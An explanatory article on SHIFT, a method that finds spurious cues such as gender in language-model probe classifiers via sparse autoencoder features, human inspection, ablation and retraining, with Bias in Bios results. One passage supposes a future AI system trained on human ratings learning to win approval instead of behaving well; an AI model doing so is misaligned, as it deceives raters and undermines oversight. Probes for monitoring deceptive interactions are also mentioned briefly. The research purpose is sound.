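# Removing spurious cues from classifiers by ablating sparse autoencoder features

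## What is a spurious cue, and why look for it inside the model?

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, or nurse and professor. Developers often build one by fitting a small extra layer to the internal state of an existing language model. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier can label all of that data correctly by learning only to tell women from men, but it will then misclassify a text about a male nurse. Gender is a spurious cue here, meaning a signal that predicts the training label but that nobody meant the classifier to use.

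Most remedies depend on labels that record whether each example contains the cue. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a remedy that needs no such labels and looks for the cue in the language model's internal state instead of in the data.

### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector, and later layers compute their own vectors from it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes such a vector as its input. For an activation x, the probe computes the score

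w · x + c

where the weights w and the constant c come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Training the probe leaves the language model itself unchanged.

Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the layers of a network contribute. Probes now have practical uses too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using them to monitor for high-stakes or deceptive interactions, often with less compute than a second model would need to read the full text.

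The profession classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is a linear probe. Marks and colleagues ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, and averaged the activation vectors from its second-to-last layer over all the tokens. They trained the probe on those averages with logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification. They built a second classifier the same way on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google.

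This procedure doesn't specify which property of the text the probe should use. Logistic regression takes vectors and labels and finds a direction that separates the labels. Probes meant to detect whether a statement is true have the same problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers found such probes could fail on something as simple as a negated sentence, and suspected that the probes had learned properties that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

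### The biographies

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the usual informal definition of spurious correlations: features "that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general". Whether a feature is unreliable depends on the classifier's task. For example, gender would be the right feature to use if the task were to predict gender.

Much of the research on this problem uses Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper of the same name. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The search produced 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens. The label comes from the first sentence, and the classifier is given only the rest. In the paper's invented example,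 the first sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse, and the classifier has to predict "nurse" from the remaining text, which mentions her degree and her experience in patient support and diabetes education.

Online biographies are usually written in the third person, so De-Arteaga and colleagues used the pronouns to label each subject with a binary gender that the subject had probably chosen. They acknowledge that a binary scheme leaves some people out and that the subjects may not have written the biographies themselves.

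Gender and occupation are partly correlated in the full dataset. For instance, women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on word occurrence, and it recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. To check whether explicit markers of gender had an effect of their own, they removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with that classifier, and for 12.2% with one based on word embeddings (vectors that represent word meanings).

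Marks and colleagues made the problem much harsser by selecting two subsets:

- The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincide in every example.
- The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, with labels for both profession and gender.

The Pythia probe was trained on the ambiguous set and tested on the balanced one. On the balanced set, a perfect profession classifier would score 100% for profession and 50% for gender, and a pure gender classifier would score the reverse. The probe scored 62% for profession and 87% for gender, according to *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, a post by one of the paper's authors. These scores imply that it identified the profession correctly for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of the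 female professors and male nurses, so its output usually matched gender when gender and profession conflicted.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more biographies of male professors and female nurses cannot fix the classifier. A classifier that uses only gender and one that uses only profession give the same answer on every biography in the ambiguous set, so any measure of training error that compares answers with labels is equal for both, however large the set is. Whether training produces the first or the second therefore depends on something other than the labels, presumably on which property is easier to read from the activations.

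The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such a task underspecified because several different features would each allow perfect accuracy on the training set, and the training set does not determine which one to use. The usual safeguard, a test on examples held back from training, does not expose the problem because those examples come from the same source and contain the same coincidence. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that machine learning models that score equally well on held-back data can behave differently once they are in use.

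Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved a version of the claim that covers cues whose link to the label is strong but imperfect. In their model the data come from several environments, which might be different hospitals or different websites. Within each environment e, the spurious part of the input is

X_sp = μ_e Y + noise

where Y is the label and μ_e measures how the cue follows the label in that environment. If μ_e is the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the intended signal. The reason is fairly intuitive. The method they study recognises the intended signal by its stability across environments, and a cue that never varies is just as stable. The proof assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise, so it does not transfer directly to a language model. Their practical advice is nonetheless sensible: when the environments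 are too alike, varied data usually helps more than extra data of the same kind. In one of their synthetic tests, greater variation between environments raised the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%.

Breaking the tie therefore requires information from outside the training set. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that this information must often be knowledge about the task itself, which larger datasets and models do not supply.

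### When nobody can label the cue

One source of outside information is cue labels, which record whether the cue is present in each example. They are useful only if some examples have the cue without the target, or the target without the cue. Gender labels for the ambiguous set would duplicate the profession labels. Adding a few hundred male nurses and female professors would make the gender labels useful, and Marks and colleagues call such labelled data disambiguating. Developers who have it can choose among many established methods, including concept erasure, which uses the labels to remove the cue from the model's activations.

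Sometimes no such data is available, often because each class comes from a different source. In 2020, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of dataset those groups had used. The negative examples were 112,120 images from a single American research hospital. The positive examples were 408 images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore perfectly predicted disease. DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

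They also found that the networks had been using the style of the laterality marker, the small letter on an X-ray that identifies the side of the body. Moving a marker typical of the positive images onto a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the predictions. The second reason cue labels can be missing is that people label the cues they have thought of, and it is hard to imagine anyone labelling thousands of X-rays for shoulder position before knowing it was a problem. DeGrave and colleagues found these cues only by examining trained networks with tools that show which parts of an image affect the output. Networks trained on a second dataset, with both classes from one region of Spain, had a similar loss of performance on outside images, so choosing the sources more carefully had not been enough.

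Marks and colleagues also have future AI systems in mind. A system trained on human ratings might learn to win approval instead of behaving well, and if the raters cannot tell the two apart, they cannot label the difference. *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* states the problem more precisely. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in it. If we have only those inputs, we cannot tell from the outputs which classifier is the good one. But the two may compute their answers differently, and we can inspect their activations.

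### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each number in an activation vector belongs to one neuron. The simplest way to inspect a model, going through its neurons one at a time, mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Marks and colleagues had the same problem with the profession classifier. One of its influential neurons responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether it was more related to gender or to profession.

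A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many neurons. Because there are more directions than neurons, every neuron takes part in several patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. Despite this doubt, it still makes sense to look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful neurons.

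### Sparse autoencoders and features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented it as a remedy for superposition. In the same year Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions. An SAE rewrites each activation vector x as

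x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one from a large learned dictionary. The non-negative number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that direction is present in x. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the SAE error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. A feature is a direction vᵢ together with its activation fᵢ(x).

The training objective penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the feature activations, so the SAE has to rebuild each vector from few features. Training also fixes every direction at length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the activation penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

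For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, using about two billion tokens of general text. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its output, between 54 and 108 features were active on an average token. The features accounted for 85% to 96% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer, and the rest is in the error term, which nobody can interpret.

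An SAE is trained without labels, including any for gender, and its features are numbered directions without names. To find out what a feature represents, a person looks at the passages where it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. One feature in the profession classifier was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". Another responded to words about nursing, including "RN" and "nurse".

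Marks and colleagues asked human raters to score the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from 0 to 100. The neurons most influential in the profession task averaged 36.0, and the most influential features averaged 81.5. Features picked at random averaged 52.8, so many are still hard to interpret. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may have more practice at this kind of interpretation than most people. An interpretable feature can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

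The method may not do entirely without disambiguating data, because the general text used to train the SAE presumably mentions some male nurses. A commenter on *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* suggested that the interpretations work mainly because of such passages. The author replied that biographies from the ambiguous set alone would probably have worked about as well, since a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise in any text. He conceded that subtler cues in larger models could be harder to identify. Either way, nobody has to label the extra text. A person distinguishes the intended cue from the spurious one by applying their understanding of the task to features instead of examples.

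### What ablation does

To ablate a feature is to hold its activation at zero while the model runs. In terms of the equation, the activation vector x becomes

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

and the rest of the model carries on from x′. Some experiments use the feature's average activation in place of zero. If the feature lies in the layer that a linear probe reads, the effect is easy to calculate: the probe's score falls by fᵢ(x) (w · vᵢ), averaged over the tokens. A feature that is inactive on a text, or whose direction is at right angles to the probe's weights, makes no difference. Features in earlier layers act on the score indirectly, through everything the model computes after them.

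Ablating a feature removes only that direction's contribution. If several features carry information about gender, all of them must be ablated, and any part of the cue in the reconstruction error ε(x) will remain.

Marks and colleagues proposed inspecting the features that a classifier relies on, judging whether each one is relevant to the task, and ablating the irrelevant ones. They named this method SHIFT.

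## How does SHIFT find and remove a cue?

SHIFT stands for Spurious (in some places Sparse) Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It needs a classifier, the labelled data that trained it, and SAEs for the language model underneath. Marks and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Compute the classifier's feature circuit, which is the set of SAE features that contribute most to its accuracy on the training data.
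2. Have a person inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with the ablation in place.

None of these steps uses cue labels, so the training data can be the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses. The person in step 2 supplies the outside information needed to distinguish gender from profession.

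### A small example

Suppose a probe uses only two features, one active on the word "she" and one active on nursing vocabulary. It computes

score = 2.0 × "she" + 1.0 × "nursing" − 1.1

and a positive score means nurse. The "she" feature has an average activation of 0.9 in biographies of women and 0.1 in biographies of men, which occasionally mention a wife or a female colleague. The "nursing" feature averages 0.8 for nurses and 0.2 for professors. To keep things simple, treat every biography as average for its group. Female nurses then score 1.5 and male professors score −0.7, so the probe gets its whole training set right.

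In this simple case, a feature's attribution score is its weight times the difference between its average activations in the two training classes. For "she" that is 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6, and for "nursing" it is 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. The scores add up to 2.2, the full gap between the two classes, and "she" accounts for almost three quarters of it. A person who looks at both features would keep "nursing" and ablate "she".

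| Group | Before ablation | After ablating "she" | After refitting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1.5 (nurse) | −0.3 (professor) | 0.3 (nurse) |
| Male professors | −0.7 (professor) | −0.9 (professor) | −0.3 (professor) |
| Male nurses | −0.1 (professor) | −0.3 (professor) | 0.3 (nurse) |
| Female professors | 0.9 (nurse) | −0.9 (professor) | −0.3 (professor) |

Before the ablation, the probe misclassifies male nurses and female professors. Afterwards, gender doesn't affect the score, but the probe labels everyone a professor. Training set the constant to −1.1 when "she" still contributed heavily to the score, and the nursing feature alone is too weak to overcome it. Setting "she" to its average of 0.5 instead of zero wouldn't help, because the probe would then label everyone a nurse.

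Retraining fixes this by moving the threshold. If the retrained probe predicts "nurse" whenever the nursing activation exceeds 0.5, it classifies all four groups correctly. The ambiguous set is enough to find that threshold, since "she" is zero in every biography and only "nursing" still separates the two classes. The developer can also notice the damage without cue labels, because the ablation lowers accuracy on the ambiguous set from 100% to 50%.

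Retraining can also bring the cue back if the ablation was incomplete. Suppose a third feature, for female first names, has an activation of 0.7 for women and 0.1 for men, and the original probe gave it no weight. Its attribution score is zero, so nobody inspects it. But it separates female nurses from male professors just as well as "nursing" does, and retraining might give the two features equal weight. Male nurses and female professors would then both score exactly at the new threshold.

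### The effect of a single feature

In a real model the calculation is harder because most features lie in earlier layers and affect the probe only indirectly. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings (the vectors that the model first looks up for each token). In every layer, they also trained SAEs on the output of the attention sublayer (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP sublayer (which processes each token separately), and the residual stream. Up to the layer that the probe reads, there are about half a million features in Pythia-70M and over a million in Gemma-2-2B.

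To rank them, Marks and colleagues need a measure of how well the classifier is doing. They suggest

m = −log C(y|x)

where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y for the text x. The metric m is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and it grows as that probability falls.

The importance of an activation a is its indirect effect on m. In general the definition involves two inputs:

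IE(m; a; x_clean, x_patch) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

The "do" notation means the model runs on x_clean, but with a forced to the value it had on x_patch. For example, x_clean could be "The teacher" and x_patch "The teachers", and m could measure how much more likely the model makes "are" than "is". If copying one neuron's activation from the plural phrase makes "are" much more likely, that neuron matters for grammatical number.

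Biographies don't come in such pairs. Someone could create them by swapping the pronouns, but only if they already suspected gender. SHIFT therefore uses a version that requires a single text and replaces the activation with zero:

IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

A positive indirect effect means that the loss rises when the feature is off, so the feature was helping the classifier give the training label. For female nurses, a feature for female pronouns helps just as a feature for hospital words does. Both features therefore have positive indirect effects, which can't show which one the classifier should use.

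Marks and colleagues can compute this effect only if the features are part of the model's computation, so they replace each activation vector x with the sum of its features, offset and SAE error. This sum equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same, but they can now change each feature activation. They must also hold the error term fixed when they calculate gradients. The error is the part of x that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, so if it were free to adjust, it would cancel any change in a feature and every feature would appear to have no effect.

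### Estimating the effects cheaply

The exact method requires a separate run of the model for every feature on every text. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper estimate that uses gradients. The gradient of m with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes when that activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the intended change gives

IE ≈ (gradient of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

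which for ablation is minus the activation times the gradient. For an SAE feature, the gradient is the dot product of its direction vᵢ with the gradient of m with respect to the whole activation vector. One backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training, supplies the gradients for all features at once. In the two-input version, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every activation in the model. Nanda calculated that for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, this makes it about 30,000 times faster to test every attention head at every position.

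The estimate assumes that m changes linearly, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose the probe gives a text about a female nurse a score of 4, and a gender feature in the probe's own layer adds 5 to that score. Ablating the feature lowers the score to −1, and with logistic regression the loss rises by 1.30. But at a score of 4 the probe already gives the correct label a probability of 98%, so the gradient of the loss is small and the estimate is only 0.09, about a fourteenth of the true effect. On any one text, the estimate still ranks the features in the probe's layer correctly, from most helpful to most harmful, because it is proportional to what each one adds to the score. In an average over many texts, however, texts with a probability near 50% count for much more than texts like this one.

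Marks and colleagues used a more accurate estimate based on integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only at the activation's current value, this method averages it over several points on the way to the replacement value:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α (gradient of m at α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The paper used N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For ablation, a_patch is zero, so the method measures the gradient with the feature at 0%, 10%, and so on up to 90% of its actual strength. In the female nurse example, it gives 1.48, which is somewhat higher than the true value of 1.30 but much closer.

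The better estimate takes more compute. When one component of the model feeds into another, the method can't handle both at the same time, so the extra compute grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues say in an earlier version of their paper that this was practical for them because their models were small.

They compared both estimates with the exact effects on 30 sentences from a grammar task. The simple gradient estimate was generally good, but it underestimated the effects in the first MLP sublayer and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients were considerably more accurate there. This partly agrees with Nanda's experience that the simple estimate works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues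 (2024) also found two ways the simple estimate fails, both of which can make an important component look unimportant.

Wrongly omitting a feature from the ranking harms SHIFT more than wrongly including one, because nobody inspects an omitted feature, while an unnecessary inspection takes only a minute or so. The early layers are a likely place to find gender information, since a word like "she" is recognisable from its embedding alone. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, 10 of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia-70M come directly after the embedding layer.

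### Turning the scores into a circuit

A feature has a separate effect at every token of every biography, and the procedure needs one number per feature. In the grammar task, where all sentences follow a template, Marks and colleagues kept the positions apart because the third word always plays the same role. The third word of a biography could be anything, so for the profession classifier they added up a feature's effects over all the tokens in a text and then averaged these sums over the texts:

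score of feature i = average over texts x of Σ_t IE(m; fᵢ at token t; x)

Adding up the effects credits a feature for "she" every time the pronoun appears. Averaging over both classes is also useful because it largely cancels out the effects of a feature that is equally active in all biographies and always pushes the score towards "nurse". Such a feature lowers the loss on nurses and raises it on professors.

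The circuit consists of the features whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. For the Pythia-70M classifier the threshold was 0.1, which left 67 features. The Gemma-2-2B circuit had 46. The procedure also scores connections between features, using a separate threshold of 0.01 on Pythia-70M, which lets researchers draw the circuit as a diagram. SHIFT needs only the list of features, because it ablates features rather than connections.

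The threshold is arbitrary, as *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* notes. For their grammar circuits, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds by hand so that people would have a manageable number of items to label. A lower threshold would catch more weak gender features but require more reading.

Their grammar experiments give some idea of how much a short list leaves out. They measured a circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is held at its average value:

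faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit working normally, m(M) is the metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the metric with everything held at its average. For one type of sentence, an annotated Pythia-70M circuit with 86 features and error terms had a faithfulness of only 0.21. So a circuit small enough to read may explain a fairly small part of what the model does. But in the same experiments, ablating only a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the SAE errors left in place. SHIFT depends on this second result because it has to disable the classifier's use of gender, not reproduce the classifier from the listed features.

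Some parts of the model have large effects but are not inspected. SAE errors are scored like everything else, but they have no interpretation for a person to judge. In Gemma-2-2B, some features are active mainly or only on the special token that marks the start of a text. They can strongly affect the output, but the words they promote are generally uninformative, so Marks and colleagues neither inspected nor ablated them.

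### What the inspector sees

Marks and colleagues inspected the features themselves using Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages that most strongly activate each SAE feature and the feature's direct effects on the model's next-word predictions. In the earlier version of the paper, which covered only Pythia-70M, they looked at passages from the Pile, a public text collection for training language models, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated each feature.

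The passages show what activates a feature, and the words it promotes show how it affects the model's output. Many features in the Pythia circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, while a few respond to passages about professional topics, such as science and academia.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma classifier's circuit. Removing them left 12 features in the Pythia circuit and 3 in the Gemma circuit.

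The inspector judges whether each feature is relevant to the task, rather than whether it represents gender, so SHIFT can in principle find a cue that nobody suspected. For example, an inspector who expected gender bias but found a feature for the formatting of university web pages would ablate that too. This only works if people can recognise what a feature represents and agree on what the task requires, both of which are unusually easy in the profession task.

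### Ablation and retraining in the real classifier

Once the list is final, the model runs with all the irrelevant features ablated at every token. Later layers compute their activations from the changed input, so ablating a pronoun feature near the embeddings can also weaken later gender features that the inspector never saw.

Zero is a more natural choice for SAE features than for neurons, because a sparse feature is off on most tokens, while zero has no special meaning for a neuron. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) adds that, for a well-trained SAE, setting features to zero amounts to setting activations to their mean. When Marks and colleagues ablated neurons for comparison, they used the neurons' mean values. But zero can be a poor replacement value for a feature that is active in half of the texts, as in the small example above, and a pronoun feature averaged over a whole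 biography is such a feature.

For the optional last step, Marks and colleagues ran the ambiguous set through the ablated model and trained a new linear probe on the resulting activations, without retraining the language model itself. Every weight of the probe can change in this step, so it is a much larger adjustment than moving the threshold in the small example. It helped most with Gemma-2-2B, where the ablation had damaged the classifier's performance. Retraining the probe restored that performance without bringing back the dependence on gender, even though the training data still contained only male professors and female nurses.

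### Scoring the features of a single layer

Much of the work in step 1 comes from tracing effects through many layers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, avoided this by using one SAE on the same layer as the probe. The attribution score of feature i is then

(vᵢ · w) × (average activation in class 1 − average activation in class 2)

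where vᵢ is the feature's direction and w holds the probe's weights. This is the calculation from the small example, with vᵢ · w in place of the weights 2.0 and 1.0. Taking the difference between the classes filters out features that are equally active in both.

Because the probe is linear, the formula does not approximate its score. All the feature scores, plus a corresponding term for the SAE error, add up exactly to the gap between the two classes' average probe scores. If the activations are stored, the calculation needs no further runs of the model. The formula doesn't apply if the SAE and the probe are on different layers, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend returning to the gradient estimate in that case.

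They found that a single SAE can perform well if it uses a newer design such as TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active. They selected a fixed number of top-ranked features instead of setting a threshold, and they had to increase that number for larger models. They call the best choice of number an open problem, so the cutoff is still arbitrary.

### Replacing interventions with regression

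Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, dispense with interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, is named after the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero or close to it. For the profession task, they take the SAE features from one layer, average them over the tokens of each biography to get a vector z, and look for coefficients A that minimise

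prediction loss(y, A · z) + λ Σᵢ |Aᵢ|

where y is the profession label and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The features with the largest coefficients go to a person for inspection, as in SHIFT. Collecting the activations takes one forward pass per text, and there are no backward passes through the language model.

SHIFT and CircuitLasso also ablate features differently. SHIFT puts the edited features back into the language model and continues the forward pass, while CircuitLasso sets the irrelevant features to zero and gives the rest directly to a linear classifier. That classifier never receives the SAE error, so it can't pick up gender from the error, but it also loses any information about profession the error contains.

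Yin and colleagues timed both methods on three models. None of the times include the manual inspection.

| Model | SHIFT | CircuitLasso | SHIFT with retraining | CircuitLasso with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 257.6 s | 36.5 s | 356.3 s | 61.9 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371.2 s | 47.2 s | 476.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908.4 s | 107.4 s | 1,056.0 s | 125.2 s |

Without retraining, CircuitLasso is about seven times faster on the smallest model and more than eight times faster on the largest. The time saved may matter less in practice than these ratios suggest, because a person still has to inspect the selected features. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso saves about 13 minutes, and the two methods selected 59 and 71 features. If a person needs a minute for each feature, inspection takes around an hour with either method. Part of the speedup comes from using only one layer, which the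 attribution score of Karvonen and colleagues also does.

Indirect effects describe the classifier the developer already has, whereas the regression coefficients describe a new classifier that the regression trains. Yin and colleagues caution against reading these coefficients as exact causal effects. When several features carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, so the developer could miss a redundant gender feature. That feature would have no effect at first because its coefficient is zero, but a classifier retrained on the remaining features could start to use it.

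Yin and colleagues have evidence that regression can recover circuits about as well as interventions can. They tested their regression method, CircuitLasso, on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of mostly artificial transformers whose true circuits are known, using the models' ordinary components instead of SAE features. CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 for a method based on integrated gradients. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per task, and the other method took 49.1. About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missing connections.

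## How well did it work on the profession classifier?

After SHIFT and retraining, both of the classifiers that Marks and colleagues built were about as accurate as classifiers trained on unbiased data. The test used the balanced set, in which half of the people are male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues recorded three accuracies:

- Profession accuracy is the share of biographies for which the classifier gives the right profession.
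- Gender accuracy is the share for which its answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. For a profession classifier, 50% is ideal.
- Worst-group accuracy is the profession accuracy in whichever of the four gender-profession groups does worst.

| Method | Pythia-70M: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
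| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a probe trained on balanced data, where gender is useless for predicting the profession. It is a skyline, a comparison method with information the tested method lacks. SHIFT with retraining matches the oracle's profession accuracy on both models, but its accuracy on the worst group is 2.9 points lower on Pythia and 0.2 points lower on Gemma. Marks and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

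### How profession and gender accuracy are linked

The profession and gender columns are two views of the same answers. Call male professors and female nurses the stereotypical groups, and female professors and male nurses the counter-stereotypical ones. Let a be the classifier's profession accuracy on the stereotypical half of the balanced set and c its profession accuracy on the other half. Then

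profession accuracy = (a + c) / 2

In the stereotypical half, an answer that is right about the profession also matches the gender. In the counter-stereotypical half, an answer matches the gender only when it is wrong about the profession, which happens in a share 1 − c of cases. So

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c) / 2

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

a = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 0.5

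c = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 0.5

For the original Pythia classifier, a is 0.619 + 0.874 − 0.5 = 99.3% and c is 0.619 − 0.874 + 0.5 = 24.5%. The same calculation for the other rows gives these values, which rounding in the published figures could shift by about 0.1:

| Method | Pythia-70M: stereotypical (a) | Counter-stereotypical (c) | Gemma-2-2B: stereotypical (a) | Counter-stereotypical (c) |
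|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 99.3 | 24.5 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Random features ablated | 99.3 | 24.3 | 99.6 | 35.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 98.7 | 52.3 | 99.4 | 30.8 |
| SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Oracle | 92.4 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

Subtracting c from a gives a − c = 2 × gender accuracy − 1. A gender accuracy of 50% therefore means only that a equals c, so the classifier is equally accurate on both halves of the test set, whether that accuracy is high or low. A classifier that always answers "nurse" has a gender accuracy of 50%, as does one that flips a coin. The figure is informative only alongside a high profession accuracy. It also doesn't measure how much information about gender remains in the activations, because it is based only on the classifier's answers.

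The equation also shows that a gender accuracy near 50% can still leave a meaningful gap in error rates. The retrained Gemma classifier's gender accuracy of 52.4% corresponds to a gap of 4.8 points, with 2.6% of the stereotypical biographies misclassified and 7.4% of the counter-stereotypical ones. Male nurses and female professors are therefore still almost three times as likely to be misclassified as female nurses and male professors. On Pythia the risk is nearly double, at 8.9% against 4.9%. Both results are much better than those of the original classifiers, which misclassified 75.5% and 64.2% of the counter-stereotypical biographies.

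A developer in the situation SHIFT is meant for could measure a but not c, because held-back examples from the ambiguous set are all stereotypical. The debiased classifiers do worse than the originals on those examples, so a developer who picked the classifier with the best held-back accuracy would pick the biased one. On Pythia, a falls from 99.3% to 95.1% even after retraining. Some loss is expected when a classifier stops using a cue that predicts the label perfectly, and the oracle's a is lower still, at 92.4%.

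### Why ablation alone worked better on Pythia

On Pythia-70M, most of the gain in profession accuracy came from ablation, which added 26.6 points. Retraining added another 4.6. On Gemma-2-2B, ablation added only 8.3 points and retraining added another 19.0. Marks and colleagues don't explain why the two models differ.

After ablation, accuracy on the worst group in the Gemma test is 50.0%. This group can't be one of the two stereotypical groups, because they average 77.5% and the other would need an accuracy of 105%. It must therefore be male nurses or female professors. Those two groups average 74.5%, so the other must be at about 99%. If the classifier is right about nearly everyone in one counter-stereotypical group and only half of the other, it is probably predicting one profession far too often. The stereotypical groups' average is consistent with this, since it could come from roughly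 100% in one group and 55% in the other. The published figures aren't detailed enough to identify which profession is predicted too often.

This is a milder form of the problem in the small example, where ablating the "she" feature made the probe label everyone a professor. The classifier's errors now depend on profession, because its constant and weights suited the old activations but not the new ones. The errors no longer depend much on gender, since a and c are only 3 points apart. Retraining the probe alone raised profession accuracy to 95.0%, so the activations still contained the information about profession.

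One plausible reason for the difference is that the original Gemma probe was already much less accurate on one counter-stereotypical group than the other. In these groups, where gender and profession conflict, it classified 18.2% and about 53% of biographies correctly, while the original Pythia probe classified 24.4% and 24.6% correctly. Gemma's imbalance hardly matters on the ambiguous set, where gender and profession together push almost every score far from the threshold. Once the ablation removes gender's contribution, the scores lie closer to the threshold, so a misplaced threshold affects many more biographies. Pythia has a smaller imbalance after ablation, with 76.0% accuracy in one counter-stereotypical group and about 93% in the other.

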